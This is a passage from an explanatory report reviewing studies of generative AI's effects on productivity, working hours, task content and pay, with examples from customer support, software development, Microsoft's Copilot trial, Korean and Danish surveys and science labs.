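The assistant cut the time agents took to identify the problem by 27.6 per cent but shortened the whole chat by only 4.1 per cent, because identifying the problem takes about 36 seconds of a chat that lasts nearly eight minutes. Identifying the problem faster saved about 10 of the 19 seconds cut from the whole chat, so roughly half the saving came later in the chat. Ni and colleagues found that in these later stages agents with the assistant replied faster, while customers sent shorter messages and more brief confirmations.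 The effect on an agent's output is harder to judge, because agents typically handle two or three chats at once, and a shorter chat doesn't free the same amount of the agent's time.

The assistant raised customers' ratings of the service by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. But just as many customers came back within three days with the same problem, so the agents seem to have been quicker and more pleasant without solving more problems. A company that tracked only one of these measures would misjudge the improvement.

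### Software development

Early trials of coding assistants found large gains. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng and colleagues, 2023) tested 95 freelance programmers on writing a small web server. Those who had GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types, took 56 per cent less time. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui and colleagues, 2026) covers trials in the everyday work of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Those who used a coding assistant completed an estimated 26 per cent more tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

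The 26 per cent figure is based on the number of code changes developers submitted, which can rise without anyone getting more done. Developers may split one change into two, or the AI may write longer code that does the same thing. Of the 14 studies of programmers' productivity in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), nine measured how long a task took and five counted code changes or lines of code, so an average across them would combine different quantities.

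A trial in early 2025 by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, surprised most people by finding that experienced developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR recruited 16 developers to work on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with the leading models of the time. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent.

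METR's result is compatible with Peng and colleagues' because the tasks were so different. The web server was a small new program that needed no background. METR's developers already knew their projects, which left less for an assistant to contribute, and they had to meet the projects' standards. The size of the slowdown was also uncertain, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent, because the study had only 16 developers.

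METR then tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but the design no longer worked well. Fifty-seven developers, including ten from the first trial, completed more than 800 tasks starting in August 2025. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI among the returning developers and 4 per cent less among the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. More seriously, developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

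A trial will underestimate the speedup from AI if the developers and tasks that would gain most stay out of it. METR considers its new figures probably a lower bound for this reason, though it also cut pay from 150 to 50 dollars an hour, which may have put off some developers for reasons unrelated to AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speedup of 6 per cent overall, but 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected to go much faster with AI. This fits METR's explanation, because developers were most tempted to withhold those tasks.

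Other ways of measuring the gain give much larger numbers. An exploratory analysis by METR (2026) used records of seven METR technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate how long the same tasks would have taken them without it. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times as long. The analyst considered these figures a soft upper bound and thought the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

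In a survey from May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased their speed and, separately, the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median increase in value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. These figures are probably too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

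As of 2026, METR thinks recent AI probably speeds up experienced developers, but its data cannot show by how much. In its February progress report (METR, 2026), it describes the speedup from newer models as material. The 2025 slowdown should not be quoted as a finding about today's tools, but it is still useful evidence that people misjudge their own speed, though from a single small trial. Many developers have since moved from assistants to agents, which makes task time harder to measure. Some of METR's participants worked on something else while an agent ran and found it hard to state how long a task had taken.

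### Why weaker performers usually gain more, and when they don't

In most of these experiments, the people who did worst without AI gained the most from it. One reason is that the assistant supplies knowledge they lack. The support assistant that Brynjolfsson and his co-authors studied had learned from the chats of successful agents, so it could pass on habits that new agents would otherwise have taken months to pick up. Brookings calls this a form of information retrieval, in which the right answer already exists and the difficulty is finding and applying it. Experienced agents already know the answer, so they gain less.

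Another reason is that a reliable draft sets a minimum quality for everyone's work. Suppose an assistant's draft scores 6 out of 10, and that a weak writer would score 4 alone and a strong writer 7. If each submits whichever version is better, the weak writer gains 2 points and the strong writer gains nothing. If both submit the AI's draft without comparing, the weak writer still gains 2 but the strong writer loses 1. In real work, people also edit and combine versions, which may be how BCG's stronger consultants gained from GPT-4 too.

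The larger benefit for weaker performers extends beyond single companies. Firms choose whom they hire, so their employees tend to have similar levels of education. To study a wider range, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 online and had them solve a business problem with or without an assistant. Everyone did better with it, and people with less education improved most. In a trial by Brosch, Langer and colleagues, *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, German IT apprentices likewise tended to gain more on the tasks they did worst alone, including tasks beyond their training.

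However, some of the evidence that AI helps low performers most is weaker than it looks. Dell'Acqua and colleagues split the consultants who used AI by their score on a first task, done without it, and found that the bottom half improved more on the next task than the top half. Part of that difference would have appeared without AI, because people who score low partly through bad luck tend to do better the next time. A cleaner test would compare low scorers who had AI with low scorers who did not. Ni and colleagues did compare agents of similar past performance with and without the assistant, and still found that the weakest gained most.

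At Alibaba, the top fifth of recent recruits by past ratings received lower ratings when they used the assistant, and more of their customers came back with the same problem. Records show that these agents spent longer in other chats before returning to a customer and took longer to reply, which suggests that the assistant disrupted their work. Alibaba's system for matching customers to agents takes past performance into account, so top agents may have handled different cases from other agents.

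The pattern can reverse when the advice is open-ended. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) recounts an experiment by Otis and co-authors with entrepreneurs in Kenya, in which those who had been doing well did better with AI and those who had been doing badly did worse. An assistant can give a shopkeeper ten suggestions, but the shopkeeper has to know which ones suit the shop. In the example of the two writers, this is like an AI draft whose value varies from 3 to 9. A person who can recognise a 9 gains a lot, while one who accepts any draft may lose.

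*Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper about study materials, proposes that, as a general rule, gaps narrow when the AI supplies expertise that weaker users lack or does the task reliably well, and widen when the user has to decide what to accept. The rule fits most of the results, but it doesn't divide them cleanly, because Alibaba's agents were also free to accept or reject each suggestion. Their decisions were probably easier than the entrepreneurs'. An agent can usually tell at once whether a suggested reply suits a customer whose parcel is late, while an entrepreneur may not find out for months whether a price cut was a good idea.

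Skill at using AI could therefore become a source of inequality separate from skill at the job. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had students learn a technical subject with either an AI model or traditional materials. The ability to question the model and to filter and check its answers predicted who gained from AI, while prior knowledge and grades did not. Students who lacked this ability gained little or even lost. Using AI does not automatically teach this judgement. After the trial by Wiles and colleagues, the consultants who had worked with ChatGPT were worse than the control group at guessing which problems it could solve.

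### From one task to a working week

A saving of 40 per cent on a task sounds as if it should transform a job, yet many workers report that AI saves them only an hour or two a week. Both can be true. Suppose that the tasks for which an assistant is useful fill 15 per cent of a 40-hour week, or six hours, and that it cuts the time for them by 40 per cent:

share of the week saved = share of the week the tasks fill × saving on those tasks = 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.06

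The worker saves 2.4 hours, or 6 per cent of the week. If she uses the assistant only half the time, she saves 1.2 hours. Even a perfect assistant that did the tasks instantly could save her at most the six hours they take. If she spent the 2.4 hours on more of the same mix of work, her output would rise by about 6.4 per cent (1/(1 − 0.06) − 1).

The time an assistant saves each week often depends more on how much of the week a task takes up than on the percentage saved on that task. Support agents who resolve 15 per cent more issues per hour spend 13 per cent less time on each, about a third of the 40 per cent saving in the writing experiment. But if they answer customers for the entire 40-hour week, they save the equivalent of 5.2 hours, more than twice the 2.4 hours saved by a worker who spends six hours a week drafting.

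Experiments tend to find large savings on individual tasks, but they don't measure how much of the working week those savings apply to. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), which describes the trial of Microsoft's Copilot, points out that participants in laboratory experiments concentrate on one task and receive a tool well suited to it. At work, people have to notice that a task suits the tool, find the relevant files and explain the background before the assistant can start. A fair estimate for the week would average over all the tasks in the job, including those where AI doesn't help or makes the result worse.

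The same arithmetic also helps check large claims. The Work AI Institute reports an average saving of 11 hours a week. If AI cuts the time tasks take by 40 per cent, saving 11 hours requires tasks that would take 27.5 hours without it, or more than two-thirds of a 40-hour week. That is hard to reconcile with surveys in which most users turn to AI for a few tasks. If AI cut the time by 80 per cent, 13.75 hours of suitable tasks would be enough, which is more believable for a programmer who works with agents than for the average office worker.

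Better tools should raise both numbers, since they save more time on each task and help with more tasks. They also make the gains easier to overstate. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. If the dashboard takes one hour with AI and would have taken ten by hand, the researcher may report saving nine hours. But nobody would have built it without AI, so the researcher has spent an extra hour on a dashboard that may not be worth much. This is one reason why METR's respondents reported a much larger increase in speed than in value, and why adding up the time saved on each task can overstate how much time people save overall.

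## What happens to the time that is saved

Suppose Helen, the hypothetical accountant, saves two hours a week because an assistant drafts her commentary on the monthly accounts. She can do more of the same work, such as accounts for another department, or turn to other tasks, such as a forecast she never gets round to. She can also rest during working hours or go home earlier.

These four uses look very different in economic statistics, which mostly measure output per worker or per recorded hour. The table assumes that Helen's pay stays the same and that her 40 hours of work now take 38.

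| Use of the two hours | Output per worker | Output per recorded hour | Effect on Helen |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of the same work | Up 5.3% | Up 5.3% | More work for the same pay |
| Other tasks | Depends on what the tasks are worth | Depends on what the tasks are worth | Better off if she prefers the new tasks |
| Rest during working hours | No change | No change | Less effort for the same pay |
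| Shorter hours | No change | Up 5.3% if the employer records the change | More free time |

Many employers record 40 hours for salaried staff however long they work, so the records can miss both shorter hours and rest during the workday. Productivity figures can therefore stay flat even if AI saves time. In Denmark, 85 per cent of chatbot users told Humlum and Vestergaard that they spent the saved time on other tasks, but workers elsewhere give different accounts, and self-reports don't always match software records.

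### The Microsoft Copilot trial

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, by Dillon, Jaffe, Immorlica and Stanton, reports the best evidence on ordinary office work, from a trial of Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft ran the trial with 66 firms and 7,137 knowledge workers, mostly analysts, project managers and other professionals in early or mid-career. Starting in September 2023, each firm gave Copilot licences to a random subset of its participating workers, and the researchers followed those with and without licences for up to six months.

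Microsoft's software recorded when people read emails, joined meetings and edited documents, so nobody had to estimate how much time they saved. The researchers could not see the content of the emails, meetings or documents. They counted a stretch of email work as continuing as long as the person opened another message within 15 minutes.

In the November 2025 version of the paper, the 80 per cent of licensed workers who used Copilot spent two hours a week less on email during the second half of the trial. That is about a sixth of the 11.7 hours the average participant had spent on it before. They also worked less outside their regular hours. Dillon and her co-authors detected no other change in how much people worked or in their mix of tasks.

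The May 2025 version gave a much larger saving of 3.6 hours, because it estimated the effect on regular users only, meaning people who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks. The average effect of being offered a licence was 1.3 hours. Dividing one by the other gives the share of workers whom the offer turned into regular users:

effect of the offer ÷ effect on regular users = 1.3 ÷ 3.6 = 0.36

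This method attributes the whole saving to that 36 per cent. If occasional users also saved a little time, 3.6 hours is too high for the regular ones. The November version avoids most of this problem by counting everybody who used the tool. If nobody in the comparison group had Copilot, a saving of two hours for 80 per cent of workers means that the offer saved 1.6 hours on average, which is not far from 1.3. The two versions differ mainly in who they count as a user. A firm that buys licences for all its staff should expect each licence to save roughly an hour and a half a week on email, if its staff and tools resemble those in the trial.

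It is less clear where the time went. According to the May version, people with a licence answered as many email conversations as before, at about the same speed. Of the 1.3 hours they saved, 18 minutes (just under a quarter) came from outside their usual working day, so their hours got shorter, at least as far as email is concerned. During the day they gained 1.4 hours of what the researchers call concentration time, which means blocks of at least half an hour without email. A long coffee break would also count. They finished about the same number of documents as before.

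Most of the saved time is therefore unaccounted for. People may have rested, worked in programs that Microsoft doesn't make, or talked to colleagues in person. The finding that the mix of tasks did not change applies only to email, online meetings and documents.

### Why meetings did not get shorter

People used Copilot more in Teams, Microsoft's online meeting program, than in any other application, yet they spent as long in meetings as before. An earlier report on the trial, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), suggested that transcripts and summaries make live meetings more useful. Workers might then use the time saved in each meeting to do other work there, such as brainstorming, instead of spending less time in meetings.

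The later paper puts more weight on coordination. Workers can change how they handle their own inboxes, but a group has to agree before it can shorten or drop a weekly meeting, and most participants' colleagues did not have Copilot. Time in recurring meetings barely changed. Workers can join a meeting late or leave early without the group's agreement, and the share of meetings in which they did so rose by half a percentage point, from 31 per cent.

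Coordination is a plausible explanation, but these records can't rule out the other one. A weekly meeting that switched from status updates to brainstorming would look the same in the data if it stayed the same length. The researchers also checked whether meetings changed more for people with more licensed colleagues, and found they did not. But even in the half of the sample with the most licensed colleagues, only 37 per cent of a typical person's close colleagues had Copilot, so a trial that gave the tool to whole teams would be a much better test.

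Use also varied by employer. In the May version, people's firm alone explained 26 per cent of the variation in how often they used Copilot, while their earlier activity in email, meetings and documents explained 12 per cent. Some firms may have trained or encouraged their staff more, which would fit the survey evidence that people use AI more when their managers support it. However, each firm chose who took part, and some picked a single department, so differences between firms partly reflect differences between jobs. Either way, people with the same licence used Copilot very different amounts, which is a reason to doubt that buying the tools will be enough for the forecast to come true.

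### Rest during working hours

Suh and Oh (2026), two economists at the Bank of Korea, tried to measure the rest workers take that software records miss. For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, they surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Those who had used generative AI for work in the previous week said it had cut their working time by 3.8 per cent on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Around half of them reported almost no saving. On average, a single task accounted for about 70 per cent of a user's total saving.

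Suh and Oh also asked people to rate their current output, taking their output before they used AI as 100. The correlation between time saved and the change in output was 0.008, which is practically zero. They conclude that workers have taken the gains mainly as rest, or "on-the-job leisure", and have not used them to produce more.

The data don't fully support that conclusion, because the survey measured time saved by asking respondents how their weekly hours on each task had changed. Suppose an assistant lets Helen write commentaries twice as fast, and she now writes twice as many. Her weekly hours on commentaries haven't changed, so she would report more output and no time saved. A colleague who writes only as many as before and then rests would report time saved and no extra output. A survey of many people like these two would show no positive correlation between time saved and output,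 even though half of them had used AI to produce more.

The estimate is also imprecise. After adjusting for age, occupation, industry and other differences, Suh and Oh found no relationship between time saved and output, but the margin of error includes a rise in output of about 3 per cent for every 10 per cent of time saved. If workers spent all of that 10 per cent on the same work, their output would rise by about 11 per cent. In addition, 36 per cent of users said that their output had fallen since they began using AI, which suggests that many were still learning or found the question hard to answer.

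The direct evidence on rest is that the share of time at work that users spent on breaks or idle rose by 1.3 percentage points. If active work fills 90 per cent of people's time at work, cutting it by 3.8 per cent frees 3.4 per cent of their time at work, so rest would absorb less than half of the time saved. Some of the idle time may not be rest, because workers may be waiting for a colleague or a slow computer. People probably do use some of the saved time to rest during working hours, which employers' figures would miss, but this survey doesn't establish that rest is the main use.

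Workers seem to value the time they save. Suh and Oh measured changes in job satisfaction on a scale from −5 to +5. After they accounted for changes in output, people who saved an extra 10 per cent of their time scored 0.39 points higher. An extra 10 per cent of output was associated with a score only 0.07 points higher. The link may not be causal, because people who like AI may give favourable answers to every question about it.

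Satisfaction also depends on which tasks take less time. Suh and Oh asked whether each task gave people a sense of achievement, and found that the share of time spent on fulfilling tasks rose in some occupations and fell in others. If an assistant takes over the analysis Helen enjoys and leaves her chasing receipts, she could finish earlier and still like her job less.

### Work that expands to fill the time

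Employees who used AI at one American technology company ended up doing more work, according to early findings in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, a 2026 Harvard Business Review article. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, conducted an ethnographic study of the firm, which had about 200 employees, from April to December 2025. They observed the office two days a week, followed internal messages and held more than 40 interviews with engineers, designers, researchers and other staff.

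The company paid for AI tools but did not require anyone to use them. Even so, employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and spread their work over more of the day. Designers and product managers began to write code. Engineers then had to review that code, coach the colleagues who wrote it and finish work left half done, often after an informal request at someone's desk. Some of the time AI saved one group became extra work for another, which a study of the designers alone would have missed.

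Work also spread into breaks. People typed prompts over lunch, during meetings or while a file loaded, and some sent a last request before leaving their desks so the AI could work while they were away. They kept several tasks going at once, and some ran several agents in parallel. An engineer told the researchers that people expect to save time and work less, but "you just work the same amount or even more".

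Ye told Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school in an interview that she was most surprised by the contrast between how people felt while using AI and how they felt about their work overall. They described momentum and being able to do more while prompting and experimenting, but when they looked back on their work as a whole, some felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off. A survey about whether a tool is helpful would probably pick up the first feeling but miss the second.

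This is some of the clearest evidence that AI assistance can become close to constant, at least in one firm. It is weaker evidence that AI lengthens the working day in general, because Ranganathan and Ye had no comparison group and their article gives no figures for hours worked. The firm may have been getting busier anyway.

### Exposure to AI and longer hours

*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) compares working hours across occupations by their exposure to AI, but does not identify which workers use it. It uses the American Time Use Survey, in which people account for the previous day in 15-minute blocks, and excludes the technology sector. From 2022 to 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, weekly working hours rose more in occupations with greater exposure to generative AI. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure was associated with 3.75 more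 hours of work and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure a week.

The pattern was similar from 2004 to 2023. The same increase in exposure to AI of all kinds was associated with 2.25 extra hours of work a week, or 1.15 when looking only at changes within occupations. The leisure people lost was mostly time away from screens, such as relaxing, socialising and travelling.

Jiang and colleagues offer several reasons for the longer hours. When AI makes an hour of work more valuable, employers want more hours and workers have more reason to work them, as in the Jevons paradox. Pay was indeed higher in occupations where AI complements people's work. AI also makes it easier to monitor staff. Where workers have little bargaining power, they can't easily turn higher productivity into time off, and hours rose more there. The researchers found little sign that people were covering for colleagues who had lost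 their jobs.

Still, chatbots alone can't plausibly explain a difference of 3.75 hours. Suppose that by 2023 the share of people using AI was 30 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupations than in the less exposed ones. If AI use explained the whole difference, each additional user would have had to work 12.5 more hours a week (3.75 ÷ 0.3). Something else probably changed in office occupations between 2022 and 2023, the only two years the comparison covers.

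The long-run measure may reflect two decades of computers and smartphones as much as AI. The researchers had a language model compare job descriptions with influential AI patents, which included patents for auto-completion and multi-touch gestures. Exposure also doesn't reliably indicate use, as the low figures for clerks and receptionists showed. The study provides some evidence that technology that makes office work more productive doesn't shorten the working day, but little evidence about how an assistant affects its user's hours.

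### Why the studies disagree

In the Copilot trial, people worked a little less outside regular hours and their tasks stayed the same. In the Berkeley study, people's hours and range of tasks both grew. The studies differ in design, date, the tools people used and the kind of firm covered.

The studies' dates alone explain little of the difference in their results. Suh and Oh surveyed Korean workers in the middle of 2025, during Ranganathan and Ye's fieldwork, and found some extra rest. Jiang and colleagues found longer hours in data that end in 2023, when the Copilot trial had barely begun. If newer AI were enough to turn saved time into extra work, we would expect longer hours in Suh and Oh's survey and extra rest in the earlier data.

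The kind of firm probably matters more. Staff at a small technology company may be unusually keen to experiment and have a long list of things they would like to build, whereas the Copilot trial covered many industries and the Korean survey covered the whole workforce. But Jiang and colleagues found longer hours outside the technology sector, so if they are even partly right, the kind of firm can't be the full explanation.

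Differences in the tools are a more likely explanation. The Copilot of 2023 and 2024 mainly helped with email, and other people largely determine how many emails a worker has to answer, so Helen has nothing more to do there once she has dealt with her inbox. With software, there is nearly always another feature to build, and a tool that writes it also lets designers do work they could not do before. People are more likely to use saved time for extra work when they have a backlog they care about and a tool that helps them get through it.

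The studies' designs also differ in ways that could produce opposite results from the same workplace. The Copilot trial compared people with and without licences inside the same firm. If some people's faster work raises what managers expect of everyone, both groups come under the same pressure, and the comparison won't show it. Microsoft's records also would not have shown a designer writing code in another program. Ranganathan and Ye could observe both the added pressure and this kind of work, but without a comparison group they could not tell how much of the change was due to AI.

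The tool and the design together seem the most likely explanation, though no study has tested them separately. Researchers would need to give AI to some whole teams but not others, and record total working hours and work in every program. Until then, the Copilot trial is the better guide to what happens when individuals get help with a routine chore. The Berkeley study may be closer to what happens when a whole company adopts tools that let people take on new work.

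### When saved time meets a bottleneck

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they mostly spent the time on more research.

That is far more than the saving in the Copilot trial, but it relies on people's own estimates. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, so frequent users of AI may be over-represented. Codreanu told Hall that 46 per cent of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. For somebody who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three-quarters. If the seven hours don't already allow for checking, the real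 saving is less than five and a quarter hours.

About 41 per cent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, against about 25 per cent who said it had shrunk. About 44 per cent said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as running experiments or collecting data. AI may not be the only cause, since a lab that lost funding or staff would also fall behind on its tests.

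A simple example shows how saving time could make a queue longer. Suppose that a laboratory comes up with ten hypotheses a month and can test eight, so that its backlog grows by two a month. With AI it comes up with 14. If it can still test only eight, the backlog grows by six a month and the laboratory learns no more than before:

monthly growth of the backlog = new hypotheses − hypotheses tested = 14 − 8 = 6

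If the scientists were short of time at the bench, they might use their spare hours to test more hypotheses, bringing the total to ten a month. The backlog would still grow faster than before AI, by four a month, but the laboratory would also get a quarter more results. If they are waiting for a machine or for cells to grow, extra hours won't help. A growing backlog can therefore occur with or without faster progress.

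The bottleneck matters less where researchers can test an idea on a computer. Interviewed in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu said that computational fields can complete the whole process digitally, although they still need computing power and good data. Close to a third of respondents in the physical sciences and engineering said that experiments or data collection held them back.

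A longer list of ideas could still be valuable if it let scientists pick better ones to test. Codreanu told Gamble that the survey did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. But about half the scientists said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects. If they pick from the longer list this way, they will spend some of the time they save testing ideas that were likely to be right but would not have taught them much.

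## Which tasks enter and leave a job

Most Danish chatbot users who save time say they spend it on other tasks, so the content of their jobs should be changing even if their hours are not. A job's content can change when AI creates a new task, when a task moves from one worker to another, or when people stop doing a task altogether.

Helen's office could see tasks appear, move between jobs and disappear. She now checks every figure in the assistant's draft commentary against the accounts, which is a new task because there was no draft to check before. She also uses the assistant to write small database queries that she used to request from the IT department, which moves a task from a programmer to an accountant. Nobody types up the minutes of meetings any more because software does it.

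These changes affect employment differently. Checking drafts adds work for people, automatic minutes take work away, and the queries mostly shift work from one employee to another. These effects are easy to confuse in surveys. If a researcher asked Helen about new tasks, she would probably mention the queries, which are new to her but not to the company. The programmer might report losing a task to technology, although a person still does it.

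### New tasks in Danish workplaces

The most detailed evidence on new tasks comes from the Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard. They surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations at the end of 2023 and at the end of 2024. Each time, they invited 115,000 workers and received about 25,000 complete responses.

By late 2024, 43 per cent of these workers had an employer that encouraged chatbot use, another 21 per cent had one that allowed it, and 6 per cent had one that banned it. Similar firms often chose different policies. Within an occupation, characteristics such as a firm's age, size and productivity explained 1.3 per cent of the variation in whether employers encouraged use. The table gives estimates for a typical worker under different policies.

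| What the employer does | Workers who have used a chatbot at work (%) | Workers who use one daily (%) | Users with new tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41 | 7 | 8 |
| Provides a company chatbot | 57 | 8 | 11 |
| Provides training | 69 | 9 | 16 |
| Encourages use | 76 | 18 | 12 |
| All three | 93 | 28 | 18 |

Encouragement costs an employer almost nothing, yet it was associated with more chatbot use than providing a company chatbot or training was. Users whose employers encouraged them were also about 9 percentage points more likely to say that chatbots saved them time. Where employers provided encouragement, a company chatbot and training, 19 per cent of users reported saving more than an hour a day. Training alone was associated with fewer reports of time savings, perhaps because some courses mainly teach staff what they must not do with a chatbot.

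Humlum and Vestergaard put the share of users with new tasks at about 8 per cent without any employer initiative and roughly 17 per cent with active ones. (In their plain-language summary, Humlum and Vestergaard round the top figure up to one in five.) The gap is wider if we count all workers, because employers' support also goes with more use:

workers with new tasks = share who use chatbots × share of users with new tasks

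Multiplying these shares gives about 3 per cent of workers (0.41 × 0.08) where the employer does nothing and about 17 per cent (0.93 × 0.18) where it does all three. But these are comparisons between workplaces, and an employer that promotes chatbots may be reorganising work for other reasons too.

Respondents described their new tasks in their own words. About 42 per cent of the AI-related tasks involved producing content, such as prompting a chatbot for product descriptions and refining the results. About 35 per cent involved reviewing AI output or making sure its use followed the rules, and 26 per cent involved fitting AI into the workplace. (The figures add up to slightly more than 100.) For example, lawyers reported writing policies on AI use, and software developers reported giving feedback to coding assistants to improve them.

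Many of the content tasks are not strictly new, because they would exist even if nobody used AI. Companies needed product descriptions before ChatGPT, so a marketer who now produces them with a chatbot is doing an old task differently or has taken it over from a copywriter. Review, compliance and integration make up about three-fifths of the reported tasks. If only these count as new, and each user reports a similar mix, around 10 per cent of users in supportive workplaces and 5 per cent elsewhere would have new tasks.

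Some of this work is also likely to be temporary. Once a law firm has written its first AI policy, it only needs to update it. Checking lasts longer, because the firm has to check every draft for as long as it doesn't trust the AI to work unchecked.

AI also creates new work for some people who don't use it. Four per cent of non-users said chatbots had given them extra work, as did 10 per cent of teachers who had never used one at work. The teachers mostly had to monitor and respond to pupils' use of AI, for instance by checking whether pupils had written their own homework.

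### How work can change while pay and hours do not

Humlum and Vestergaard compared how Danish workers' earnings changed between ChatGPT's release and December 2024, and ruled out average effects of chatbot use above 2 per cent. They also found no significant effect among daily users, people who said they saved more than an hour a day, or people with new AI tasks. Chatbot users do earn more than similar workers who neither use chatbots nor have an employer that encourages their use, by about 9 per cent if their own employer encourages it and 4 per cent if not, but this gap existed before ChatGPT came out.

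If Helen spends an hour less on writing and an hour more on checking and forecasting, she still works 40 hours, and official records don't show how she spent them. Fewer than 10 per cent of Danish users said they used the time they saved for more breaks or leisure. Users who reported larger time savings were more likely to report new tasks.

The lack of an effect on pay is more puzzling. Economic theory suggests that employers should pay for productivity that workers could take to a competitor, and a worker who has learned to use ChatGPT on her own can take that skill anywhere. But if other accountants can learn it just as easily, Helen's greater speed doesn't make her harder to replace. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that workers may accept the same pay because chatbots make their work easier or more engaging, or that they overestimate the benefits. Rigid pay scales can't be the whole explanation,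 because software developers and marketers have more scope to negotiate and the study found no significant effect on their pay either, although its estimates for single occupations are less precise.

The gains may also be too small to detect. Korean users in Suh and Oh's study reported saving 3.8 per cent of their working time. If employers passed on a quarter of a similar gain as higher pay, earnings would rise by about 1 per cent, which the Danish study could not distinguish from zero. The Danish study is good evidence against large effects on pay in the first two years, but it does not rule out modest ones.

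A comparison of users with non-users would also miss anything that affected both groups equally. Humlum and Vestergaard checked for such effects in several ways, and found that the 11 occupations kept a stable share of about 20 per cent of all hours and earnings in Denmark, and that 99.5 per cent of non-users said chatbots had not affected their pay. The stable share is more convincing evidence, since workers can't easily tell whether they would have received a bigger raise without chatbots.

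Humlum and Vestergaard compare AI adoption to the early years of computers, when firms spent heavily on training and reorganisation before productivity rose. On this view, the new tasks are partly an investment, and pay or employment could still change later. That is plausible, but two years of flat pay are also what we would expect if the benefits never become large.

### Whether AI lets people do other people's jobs

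The Danish records show a change in one outcome, the time that chatbot users spent working in their latest occupation. By December 2024, it had risen by about 4 per cent of a full-time job relative to non-users, as it would if four more users in every hundred had moved into their current occupation since ChatGPT's release. Removing earlier trends lowers the estimate to 1.3 per cent for all users, but the estimate for daily users is still about 4 per cent.

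The pattern was strongest in IT support and, to some extent, among office clerks. People in these jobs can often choose their own tools and don't need a formal qualification. Humlum and Vestergaard found no such effect for teachers or accountants, whose jobs require years of prior education. This fits the idea that a chatbot can supply some of the knowledge a newcomer lacks. But people who have just changed occupation may have more reason to ask a chatbot for help, so the change of occupation could be causing some of the chatbot use.

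Earnings of AI users who switched occupations grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. This gap doesn't measure the return to using AI, because most of the comparison group stayed in the same occupation and people often switch to earn more. Only about 3 of the 12 points came from moving into better-paid occupations.

Brosch and colleagues tested more directly whether AI lets people do work they have not trained for. In their German experiment, they randomly assigned 673 final-year IT apprentices at 12 vocational schools to use ChatGPT Pro or to work without internet access. After an unaided first task, each apprentice attempted one task from the national curriculum and two beyond it that required the skills of someone starting out in software or network engineering.

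On the two tasks beyond their training, apprentices with ChatGPT scored 26 to 31 percentage points higher than those without it. Part of the gain came from attempting work they would otherwise have left blank, since the share who submitted a real answer rose most with AI on the tasks that apprentices found hardest without it. Apprentices who rated themselves better at using AI generally gained more, but earlier schooling made no consistent difference. Brosch and colleagues also asked comprehension questions immediately after each task, to be answered without AI, and the group that had used ChatGPT did no worse.

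The result matters beyond IT because about 60 per cent of German workers hold an apprenticeship qualification. If AI lets many of them do parts of an engineer's or analyst's job, employers could move those tasks to lower-paid workers. At the technology company the Berkeley researchers studied, software work had similarly moved from engineers to designers, although the engineers then had to review and repair the code.

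These results do not show that apprentices can replace engineers. Brosch and colleagues say performance roughly doubled, so a gain of 26 to 31 points would bring scores to about 50 to 60 per cent, which may be far below what an employer needs from a working network. The control group also had no internet, as in the apprentices' official exams, whereas at work they could have searched the web or asked a colleague. The largest gain was on the task within the curriculum, so AI did not remove the advantage of training. An employer would also want to know how an engineer with ChatGPT, or ChatGPT alone, would have done. If the AI alone did as well as the apprentices, the task would be a candidate for automation.

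People seem to use AI for tasks outside their own occupation. OpenAI found that such tasks accounted for 43.5 per cent of the work-related ChatGPT messages it could assign to an occupation-specific task, according to *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026). Like other figures from chat logs, this one gives more weight to tasks that take many messages, and it depends on software classifying each message correctly.

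### Hiring for different jobs or rewriting the same ones

Job advertisements are evidence of what employers want people to do. If they now mention fewer tasks that AI could help with, employers may be hiring for different jobs, with fewer copywriters and more event organisers. Or they may still want copywriters but describe the job differently, with less drafting and more time with clients.

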